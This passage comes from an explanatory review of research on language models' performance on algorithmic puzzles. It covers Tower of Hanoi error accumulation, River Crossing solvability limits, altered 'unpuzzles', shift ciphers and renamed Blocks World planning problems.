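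The model in this calculation is equally likely to get any move right, whatever the number of disks, but its score falls from respectable to almost zero between five and eight disks. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse on a plot of accuracy against the number of disks. Cutting that error rate to a tenth delays the collapse by only about three disks.

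If a model gets one move in a hundred wrong, its first mistake in a long solution comes at move 100 on average, no matter how many moves remain. Shojaee and colleagues found the first mistake at about that point with ten disks. This is a good answer to the token-limit argument, but it is also what one would expect if the models know the method and make occasional mistakes.

The researchers also answered the argument from accumulated error by testing R1 without random sampling. The software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so a long answer will sometimes include an unlikely wrong one. Setting the temperature parameter to zero makes it always pick the most probable token. With this setting, R1 still collapsed, and did so slightly earlier. It failed at eight disks, while with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

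This rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but a model could still slip because the most probable token can be wrong. At temperature zero, a model also gives nearly the same answer every time, and the test had only one starting position for each number of disks. A single wrong move in that answer would therefore reduce the score for that number of disks to zero.

R1's results with normal sampling fit a constant error rate per move quite well. It solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles.

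*A model of errors in transformers (2026)* reports a more direct test. The researchers asked the model for the first moves of a ten-disk solution and varied the number of moves. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised list would be useless, and told the model to choose each disk by writing the move's number in binary and finding the rightmost 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve that the paper's error model predicts. The paper attributes the failures to small random errors that accumulate, not to a failure of reasoning.

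### A few moves at a time

If the length of the answer is the problem, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave the model the current position of the disks, asked for a fixed number of moves, and then repeated the request from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward.

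They conclude that the puzzle is hard because of its structure, not because of the length of the output. They support ruling out output length well, but their case for structure is weaker, because splitting up the list does not reduce the number of moves that have to be right. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 8% of eight-disk puzzles whether it wrote the moves in one answer or in fifty, and in a set of ten trials, all would fail about 45% of the time.

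Other results in the same study are harder to explain as slips. Gemini used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle had eight or more disks, even though each request asked for the same number of moves. When two copies of the model took turns proposing moves, they began to fail with only four disks. In most of these failures, every move was legal, but the copies moved disks back and forth indefinitely without getting closer to the goal, which suggests they were no longer following the plan.

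Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also split the puzzle up, but they corrected errors as they went. Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call includes only the information needed for that move, so a long history cannot interfere. The system generates answers for the same move until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers with warning signs such as a broken format, because the researchers expected mistakes in format and in substance to occur together.

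If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the correct move wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each vote is correct with probability $p$ = 0.99 and a move needs a lead of four votes to be chosen, the system picks the wrong move about once in 100 million moves. A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so the system has about a 99% chance of finishing it without an error. With a single vote per move, that chance would be roughly 1 in $10^{4577}$.

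MAKER completed a Hanoi task of more than a million moves without an error, and Meyerson and colleagues report that relatively small standard models were enough. This is strong evidence that a standard model can choose the right move in a 20-disk puzzle nearly every time if the task is presented one move at a time. But the researchers had to divide the task into single moves themselves, and voting works only if the right answer is already the most common one. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have organised the work on their own.

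Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for moves in small portions, but fell far short of this result. The most important difference is probably the voting, which stops a mistake from carrying over into the next position.

### Long execution with and without thinking

Solving Tower of Hanoi takes both planning and execution, so Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs only execution. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. The model then receives a list of words, looks up their numbers and keeps a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge, and each word adds one step.

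The researchers measured how many steps a model could carry out in one response before its chance of having made no errors fell below 50%. DeepSeek-V3, answering without writing out its reasoning, failed at four steps. Its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100, so thinking increased the number of reliable steps at least 25-fold. Much of this gap is expected, because a forward pass has limited depth and V3 had to do all its additions without writing any intermediate totals. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps with thinking, and GPT-5 passed 2,100.

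These results show that a reasoning model can gain a great deal on a task that requires no planning. An alternative explanation for the middle range in Apple's results, where reasoning models beat standard ones, is therefore that the reasoning models may have made fewer slips. The numbers can't be converted directly into a number of disks, because adding a number and moving a disk are different operations.

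Sinha and colleagues also found that the chance of a mistake rises as the task goes on. In a version with one word per turn, nearly all the standard models they tested got the first step right, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers changed the earlier answers in the conversation history. When all of them were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. When some were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in larger models, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text may continue a pattern of mistakes. Reasoning models were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

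In Tower of Hanoi, a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. Self-conditioning can therefore lower the score only if the earlier mistakes were legal moves, such as a detour, or were made in the reasoning trace. Length alone can also lower the score, with no earlier mistake needed.

### What a constant error rate leaves out

Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate doesn't fit this result, because the first error would then come after about the same number of moves in every large puzzle. One possible explanation, based on Chan's observation, is that the model treats a 12-disk list as too long and fills in an answer without working it out, which would make its moves less reliable from the beginning.

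The decline can also be slower than a constant error rate per move predicts. In the test by Igbinedion and colleagues, o4-mini solved about 61% of eight-disk puzzles. A constant rate would give 14% at ten disks and 0.04% at twelve, but the reported figures are 22% and 4%. Perhaps some attempts settle into a reliable routine early and others do not, so the average combines two very different error rates. The evidence is weak, because with 30 puzzles per size, 4% is about one success.

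More precise measurements exist for other algorithmic problems. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models of different sizes that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The problems were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, finding the parity of a binary string and looking up the item at a given position in a list. For each problem they generated 100 instances at each of 12 sizes, from 2 to 500 items. They then fitted the accuracy at size $n$ with

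$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

where $p_0$ is the accuracy on the tiniest instances, $p_\infty$ is the floor that accuracy approaches on huge ones, and $\nu$ sets how quickly it falls from one to the other. A constant error rate per item produces exactly this kind of curve. In addition, $\nu$ was about 26 for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 364 for the largest, which has 70 billion. Leaving the floor aside, those values correspond to 96.3% and 99.7% accuracy per number added. Doubling the number of parameters raised $\nu$ by a factor of about 1.6, so the larger models coped with longer lists, but with diminishing returns.

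These curves show no particular size at which the models lose the ability to solve the problem, which supports reading the Hanoi collapse as a gradual decline that only looks sudden. But the shape of a curve cannot prove that errors build up step by step. Accuracy fell in the same way on the lookup problem, which in principle needs only one step, although the models may have counted through the list to find the position. The study also did not test Hanoi or any standard models.

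Checker Jumping is the clearest case of a failure that accumulated errors do not explain. Shojaee and colleagues report that performance collapses at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. Claude solved 31-move Hanoi puzzles almost perfectly, and at 99% accuracy per move it would complete 24 moves 79% of the time. It must therefore make errors much more often in Checker Jumping. This is likely because several moves can be legal at once and checkers can never go back, so a legal move may still make the puzzle unsolvable. To avoid such moves, the model has to plan by looking ahead.

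This also weakens one of the replies from Shojaee and colleagues to critics, who had suggested that supplying the Hanoi algorithm did not help because the models already knew it. The reply was that supplying an algorithm did not help with Checker Jumping either, where the models were less likely to know one. However, the Hanoi algorithm determines every move, while the Checker Jumping algorithm still requires the model to carry out a long search, trying each possible move in turn and backtracking from dead ends. Supplying the algorithm can therefore fail to help in Hanoi because the model makes slips, and in Checker Jumping because the search is unmanageable.

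A list of moves alone often doesn't show which kind of mistake the model made. An illegal move may be a bad choice, or a sensible choice for a position the model had recorded wrongly. *LEAD (2026)*, a study of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, separates the two by requiring the model to write out the resulting position with each move.

All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The number of disks at which performance collapses has already changed between models released months apart, so eight may not be the limit for the leading models of late 2026.

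### Writing a program instead

The practical way to get the solution to a 15-disk puzzle is to write a short program. Lawsen asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy, each using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but few people dispute that these models can write the program. Chan argues that writing it shows a working understanding of the puzzle, and that it makes more sense to judge a model together with the tools it normally has, such as the ability to run code.

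Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. They compare the puzzles to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the students can work it out. They also argue that a model that can't follow a sequence of steps reliably is unlikely to write complex programs or coordinate tools well.

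A model may recall a correct Hanoi program from training, but it may also recall the recursive method, so the puzzle is a poor test of planning whether the model writes a program or lists the moves. The exam comparison does not quite fit either. A student who knows how to integrate but makes an arithmetic slip on page nine has shown the understanding the teacher was looking for, but would get no marks under the move-list test's scoring.

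Later models count against the strong form of the claim about complex programs. Reasoning models have since completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. However, they do so with tools that run the code and reveal mistakes along the way, whereas the Hanoi test gives no feedback until the model has written the whole list of moves.

Meyerson and colleagues defend the move list for a different reason. They accept that a program would solve the puzzle, but they use Hanoi to measure how many steps in a row a system can get right, which matters in any long task where one mistake has serious consequences. The move list suits that purpose. A better test of planning would be to ask for a program that solves a puzzle with newly invented rules, because the model could not have seen the solution before.

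## River Crossing: impossible instances and needless trips

River Crossing is another of the four puzzles in the Apple study. N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds up to k people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too, because the agents worry that rivals will poach their clients.

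Only the wording of the River Crossing puzzle is new. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, traces the puzzle to Alcuin's collection of problems from about the year 800. Later versions have jealous husbands and their wives, or missionaries who must never be outnumbered by cannibals.

With three pairs and a two-seat boat, the shortest solution takes 11 crossings. Two actors cross and one returns, then two cross and one returns again, which leaves two actors on the far bank. Their agents join them on the fifth crossing, and one complete pair comes back on the sixth. The two agents on the near bank then cross, and the last four crossings fetch the remaining actors. The sixth crossing is the hard one to find, because it brings back two people who were already across.

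### When the puzzle has a solution

If the boat holds four or more people, any number of pairs can cross. If it holds three, at most five pairs can cross, and if it holds two, at most three pairs can.

The limit arises when there are agents on both banks. Every actor must then be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. A boat with two or three seats has room for just one complete pair. If one pair crosses and another brings the boat back, each bank has as many pairs as before, so at some point all the agents still on the near bank have to cross together, and at most k of them fit in the boat.

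Before that crossing, at most k − 1 pairs can be waiting on the far bank. The travellers do best by sending k actors over first and then their k agents, but one pair then has to bring the boat back. The total number of pairs is therefore at most k + (k − 1) = 2k − 1. With four seats there is no limit, because two pairs can cross and only one has to return.

Efimova proves the same limit by listing positions. A position records only how many actors and agents are on each bank and where the boat is. With four pairs and a two-seat boat, the rules allow 26 positions. The travellers can reach 11 of them, including the start, but they cannot reach the goal.

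### The instances that nobody could solve

In the first version of the Apple study, the boat still had three seats when the number of pairs rose above five. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that those instances have no solution, as does Lawsen's rebuttal. The models' zero scores on them are therefore no evidence about the models. The simulator checks only lists of moves, so it could not accept the correct answer, "impossible".

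A better test could accept "impossible" as an answer, but it would also have to check the model's argument, because models sometimes give this answer after very little work. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) asked models to plan trips between cities under a budget. A typical failure was to try a few routes and conclude that no valid one existed.

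In the published version, Shojaee and colleagues now limit River Crossing to at most five pairs, with a two-seat boat for two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for four or five. They explain that larger groups need a four-seat boat, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They do not call the earlier instances impossible.

They also argue that the correction doesn't change their main finding, because the models mostly fail from three pairs onward, where the solution has only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking made its first illegal move as early as the fourth crossing, though it solved Hanoi puzzles with longer solutions. This is a fair point, because rare slips can't explain the failure here any more than in Checker Jumping. At 99% accuracy per crossing, a model would complete all 11 about 90% of the time.

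Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples with more than two pairs, so the models had little to memorise. This is doubtful because the classic form of the puzzle has three pairs and a two-seat boat, and people wrote down solutions to it in the 13th century. The actors-and-agents wording is much rarer, though, and a model may know the classic solution without connecting it to this version. Posing the same instance once with husbands and wives and once with actors and agents would test this, because only the names would differ.

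Another possible explanation is that River Crossing requires a search and Hanoi does not. A model that can apply the Hanoi rule can work out each move without searching, so the size of Hanoi's search space is irrelevant, although Shojaee and colleagues object that the search space for an 11-crossing solution is vastly smaller than for a 255-move Hanoi solution. The River Crossing space is indeed small, since the rules allow only 44 positions for three pairs, even when each person is tracked by name.

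A trace that Shojaee and colleagues print shows Claude having a more basic problem with just two pairs. It rejected a legal first move because it treated actor 2 as being with agent 1 and without agent 2, although agent 2 was on the same bank. Later it accepted a crossing that left actor 1 with agent 2 while agent 1 was on the other side. It then reported no violations of the rule and submitted the wrong answer.

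The prompt for this puzzle included an example of the answer format that is also a complete, valid solution for two pairs, so Claude could have copied it. Claude had a sensible plan and plenty of room to write it out, but went wrong in checking who was with whom. The researchers chose this trace to illustrate a failure, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are.

### One hundred pairs

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only instances that have a solution. They tried boats with two to four seats and groups of 2 to 100 pairs, with ten runs for each combination. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats, using few tokens. It succeeded least often and used the most tokens when four or five pairs had a three-seat boat.

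The instance with 100 pairs is easy because one method solves it. One pair stays with the boat and ferries the other pairs across, one at a time. Both banks hold only complete pairs throughout, so no one breaks the rule about agents. The ferrying pair makes 99 crossings with passengers and 98 return trips, for a total of 197. For N pairs, the method takes 2N − 3 crossings.

Five pairs with three seats need far fewer crossings but a much less obvious plan:

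| Crossings | What happens | Pairs or people on the far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Three actors cross, one returns, two cross, one returns | 3 actors |
| 5 | Their three agents join them | 3 pairs |
| 6 | One pair brings the boat back | 2 pairs |
| 7 | The three agents on the near bank cross | 5 agents, 2 actors |
| 8–11 | One actor returns, three cross, one returns, two cross | 5 pairs |

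The plan requires exactly two pairs on the far bank before the seventh crossing, because with only one pair there, four agents would have to fit into three seats. With four pairs in total, either one or two would work.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also think that the hardest instances are those near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable. However, they wrongly say that groups of more than five pairs have many solutions with a three-seat boat, which contradicts the solvability rule they give earlier in the paper.

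So a puzzle with 11 crossings can be harder than one with 197, and the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. The original graphs are also hard to interpret, because they plot accuracy against the number of pairs, but the number of seats also changes between three pairs and four. A drop in accuracy there could come from either change.

Gemini's success with 100 pairs shows that it can write out nearly 200 legal moves in a row. The eight-disk Hanoi solution it failed to produce is only slightly longer, but each Hanoi move depends on the positions of all the disks, while each trip in the ferrying solution repeats the last except for the passengers' numbers. The result is weak evidence of planning, because one simple idea is enough to solve the puzzle. It also doesn't show whether reasoning helped, since the study included no standard model.

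### Reciting the classic solution

Small changes to the wording can make River Crossing impossible or trivial. In 1998 McCarthy described 20 variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, and *LLM+AL* (2025) uses 16 of them. Adding a fourth missionary and a fourth cannibal makes the puzzle impossible. So does a rule that missionaries cannot row, because every solution includes a crossing with two missionaries in the boat. Adding a bridge lets any number of people cross.

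A model that recognises the famous river crossing puzzle may miss a change to it and give the usual solution. In an example from The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle*, a farmer has to take two chickens across a river in a boat that holds one person and two animals. Some models planned five crossings instead of one.

*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub, collects dozens of altered puzzles of this kind. In one of the simplest, a man wants to cross a river with his sheep in a boat that can carry both. According to cpldcpu, most models still proposed several trips, and some planned the crossing to prevent the man from eating the sheep. Other puzzles in the collection have no solution. One requires measuring exactly 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug, which can only measure multiples of 6. Most models tried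 various ways of filling and emptying the jugs without checking whether any could work.

People similarly tend to apply a familiar routine where it no longer fits, which, as cpldcpu notes, psychologists call the Einstellung effect. According to the collection's notes, models have also improved steadily, especially since o1, which can correct a false start before it answers.

Malek and colleagues measured the effect by taking 97 well-known puzzles and making minimal changes to the text of each until the answer was obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles". Four people graded the answers. They also looked for material the model had wrongly carried over from the original puzzle, such as an assumption or a solution step. They did not count this for o3 and R1, which often gave only a final answer.

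| Model | Original puzzles solved | Unpuzzles solved | Carried-over material, right answer | Carried-over material, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard models** | | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 7 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 13 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 12 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 2 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 6 | 52 |
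| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 48.5% | 4 | 37 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 6 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | not counted | not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 4 | 30 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not counted | not counted |

Every model did worse on the unpuzzles, the trivial versions of the puzzles, than on the originals. The six standard models fell from an average of 74% on the originals to 31% on the unpuzzles. The four reasoning models scored higher on both and fell less, from 89% to 64%.

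Training to reason may not be the cause of the improvement, because none of these models form a matched pair and the reasoning models are mostly newer. A second test, on 64 of the puzzles, included the closest thing to a matched pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning counterpart, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On the originals, the standard model scored 67% and the reasoning model 66%. On the unpuzzles, the standard model scored 53% and the reasoning model 36%. This is one early reasoning model on a small set of problems, but the result is a reason not to credit the whole improvement to reasoning.

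The second test also included a reworded version of each unpuzzle, with a new setting but the same logic. All nine models did better on the reworded versions, with gains ranging from 5 percentage points for o3 to 19 for GPT-4o. This supports Malek and colleagues' explanation that the famous wording triggers a memorised solution. However, that explanation covers only some of the failures, because o1 still got 41% of the reworded problems wrong, compared with 50% of the originals. Perhaps some of the reworded puzzles still triggered memorised solutions, or some of the answers are less obvious than the researchers intended.

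### When extra steps do harm

One unpuzzle shows how a needless procedure can lead to a right answer. An island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to say whether all the chameleons could end up the same colour. They could, because if each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, they all become maroon.

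The original puzzle has 13 purple chameleons, and the answer is no. The standard proof uses a quantity whose remainder when divided by three never changes, and shows that no single-colour island has the right remainder. o1 used this method on the easy version, found that the remainder did not rule out an all-maroon island, and answered yes. That answer is correct and would get full marks from a grader who read nothing else, but the argument is incomplete, because failing to rule something out does not show that it can happen.

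More often, answers that included material from the original puzzle were wrong. o1 gave half as many wrong answers to unpuzzles as GPT-4o, but about four-fifths of each model's wrong answers included such material (32 of 39 for o1 and 63 of 78 for GPT-4o). Of o1's 97 answers, 22 were wrong and almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

Needless steps were rarely harmless in this test because the changes usually made the original answer wrong. But the man and his sheep still get across if they make a pointless trip back and forth. That trip is an error if the question asks for the smallest number of crossings. If the question only asks how they get across, five legal crossings are a correct but clumsy answer, and Apple's simulator would accept them.

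Extra checking is different because it leaves a correct answer in place and only uses more tokens. In another trace that Shojaee and colleagues print, Claude solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly in three moves, then went over the solution six more times, at one point raising the possibility of a typo in the prompt, and kept its answer. A model is also just checking if it recalls the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, notices that this boat holds everyone and answers "one crossing", since that answer shows it took the larger boat into account.

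Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the original solution without acknowledging any difference in the question. It may be sensible in a conversation to guess that someone who asks such an odd question has probably mistyped a famous one, but a helpful answer would mention the guess. That guess is also hard to defend in an example from Global Nerdy's *Goats, cabbages, and wolves*. The blogger told ChatGPT 5 about a riverside picnic with a goat and a cabbage, at which a wolf had just arrived, and asked what to do. The question mentioned neither a boat nor any wish to cross, but ChatGPT 5 identified the classic puzzle and advised taking the goat across the river first. This single reply shows that the mistake still occurred, but not how often.

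The gap between scores on original and altered puzzles was 27 points for o1 but only 13 for the later o3, so these scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. Testing those models properly would require newly altered puzzles. Malek and colleagues have published their unpuzzles online, as has cpldcpu, and a newer model may have seen the altered versions along with their answers. It could then pass by recalling the answer to the altered puzzle, as earlier models failed by recalling the answer to the original.

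## Shift ciphers and renamed blocks: the same procedure on unfamiliar inputs

The unpuzzles changed the logic of a famous problem but kept most of its words. Researchers have also kept a problem's logic and replaced its words or symbols. A model that follows a general procedure should lose little accuracy from this change, and much less than a model that relies on familiar text.

A shift cipher is about the simplest problem of this kind. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". With a shift of 3, it becomes "vwdb". To decode it, you move each letter back by the same number of places. This works for all 25 shifts and for any message, whether or not it means anything. With a shift of 13, "fgnl" decodes to "stay" and "fgnm" decodes to the meaningless "staz".

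Some shifts are much more common on the web than others. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining how the cipher works. A researcher can therefore separate the effect of a shift's difficulty from the effect of how often it appears in a model's training data.

### Common shifts and likely messages

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested two standard models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models saw one decoded example and had to answer directly. On 100 sentences from news articles, GPT-4 decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% correctly with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large sample of web text.

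Difficulty cannot explain these scores, because moving a letter back two places is no harder than moving it back three. An inability to identify individual letters cannot explain them either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. Its wrong answers were sometimes fluent. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", encoded with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

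The content of the message mattered too. McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and made the sentences less probable, first by swapping in unlikely words and then by shuffling the word order. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on the original sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones. Bayes' rule shows why a system trained to predict text might behave like this:

$$P(\text{message}\mid\text{code}) \propto P(\text{code}\mid\text{message}) \times P(\text{message})$$

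The first factor on the right measures how well a message fits the code, and the second measures how common the message is. For an exact decoder, the first factor is zero for every message except the correct one, so the second has no effect on the answer. But if a decoder is uncertain about the last letter of "fgnm", several messages remain possible, and "stay" scores higher than "staz" because it is more common.

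The same study found a similar advantage for common tasks in sorting. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which appears far less often in web text. Reversing an order is not hard in itself, since GPT-4 did about equally well at sorting numbers into ascending (82%) and descending (80%) order, and those two orders appear about equally often in web text.

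### Three causes of error and their curves

In those tests, GPT-4 had to answer without writing any steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 and two other standard models to write down each decoded letter before giving the word. The seven-letter words ranged from common ones such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Writing out the letters raised GPT-4's accuracy from zero at most shifts to an average of 32%. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

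The study considered three influences on the remaining errors: mistakes in counting through the alphabet, memory of common shifts, and a preference for probable words. Each would produce a different curve when accuracy is plotted against the 25 shifts.

Suppose a model counts through the alphabet one place at a time and gets each count right 99% of the time. If it always counts backwards, decoding a seven-letter word with a shift of $n$ takes $7n$ counts. But moving 25 places back is the same as moving one place forward, so a model that takes the shorter way round needs only $7 \times \min(n, 26-n)$ counts.

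| Procedure | Shift 1 | Shift 3 | Shift 12 | Shift 13 | Shift 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact decoding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting backwards, 99% per count | 93% | 81% | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| Counting the shorter way, 99% per count | 93% | 81% | 43% | 40% | 93% |
| Remembering common shifts | high | high | low | high | low |

Counting errors make accuracy fall smoothly as the shift grows or, if the model counts in whichever direction is shorter, fall to a minimum at 13 and then rise again. Memory produces isolated peaks in accuracy at the common shifts. A preference for probable words may not change the shape of the curve, but it makes accuracy higher on common words than on nonsense.

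GPT-4's results showed all three patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered between 20 and 25, apart from a peak at 13, where GPT-4 decoded 70% of the common words and 26% of the nonsense words. This peak is the best evidence of memory, because a shift of 13 requires the most counting. Shifts of 1 and 3 are both common and easy, so good scores there could come from memory or from how little counting they require.

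Some of the counting errors were systematic. With a shift of 20, the right letter is 20 places back or, equivalently, 6 places forward. GPT-4 sometimes went 6 places back, apparently combining the distance of one route with the direction of the other.

Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote down with the word it then gave. Each row of this table covers 100 words:

| Shift and type of word | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Letters wrong, word wrong |
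|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, common | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote wrong letters before 55 of its 70 correct answers on common words. It could have repaired some of these by guessing the nearest real word, but that can't explain the 19 nonsense words it also got right after writing wrong letters. With a shift of 4, this happened with only one nonsense word. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that, for the familiar shift, the model can also go straight from the coded word to the answer. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote out the letters of 21 nonsense words correctly but then gave the wrong word for 14 of them.

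GPT-4's accuracy still depended on writing out the letters. When the researchers told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level it had reached without steps.

### The same ciphers with a reasoning model

McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the 2023 tests on o1-preview, an early version of o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (October 2024). o1-preview did far better than the standard models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. This 45-point drop is slightly larger than GPT-4's but proportionally smaller, since o1-preview's accuracy fell by about half and GPT-4's by three-quarters.

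How common a task was had a much weaker effect. On probable messages, o1-preview did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, and only on less probable messages did it do better with 13, the more common shift. It also sorted ordinary word lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did worse in reverse order when every word began with the letter "i".

The lengths of o1's hidden traces showed differences that its scores did not. The model used more tokens on improbable messages than on probable ones, and far more with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but using the second letters took many more tokens. On the other three kinds of task, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens.

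The longer traces for a shift of 12 are what one would expect from a model that has memorised the shift of 13. The effect of the message's probability is harder to reconcile with exact decoding, but it does not require a different procedure for improbable messages. Suppose o1-preview makes at least one error in 53% of all messages, and fully corrects 85% of those messages when they make sense but none when they are nonsense. It would then score 92% on sensible messages and 47% on nonsense. Outsiders can't check this explanation without seeing the traces.

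### Blocks World under other names

Blocks World is a classic planning problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". "Block A is on block B" becomes "object A craves object B".

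The idea of renaming comes from an earlier disguised problem by Drew McDermott. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) used it to test whether models reason abstractly or rely on their everyday knowledge of the words. To put block C on block B when B is on C, the hand unstacks B from C, puts B down, picks up C and stacks it on B. In the renamed version, the solution is to feast B from C, succumb B, attack C and overcome C from B. Conventional planning software does equally well on both versions because it treats the names only as labels.

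Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks, in both versions. The shortest solutions took between 2 and 16 actions. These are the scores without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (standard) | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (standard) | 54.8% | 0% |
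| GPT-4o (standard) | 35.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 97.8% | 52.8% |

A model's score on the ordinary version is a poor guide to its score on the renamed one. Llama beat o1-mini on the ordinary version but failed almost completely once the names were changed. Renaming also cut o1-preview's successes by nearly half. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a later paper from the same group, reports a similar drop, from 94% to 52%, on a delivery-planning problem called Logistics.

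Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in a matched pair of models. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, they tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B and its standard counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 300 four-block problems. Renaming reduced QwQ's accuracy from 96% to 35% and Qwen's from 38% to 0%. On the renamed problems, QwQ wrote about 16,000 tokens per answer and Qwen about 1,500, so we can't tell from this comparison whether QwQ did better because it used a better procedure or because it used more computation.

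### What the drop shows

The drop is strong evidence that the standard models relied on the ordinary names. Valmeekam and colleagues call the models' method "approximate retrieval". They also told GPT-4 what each new word meant, so that it could translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back. It still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% in the ordinary version, so it had some difficulty beyond working out what the words meant.

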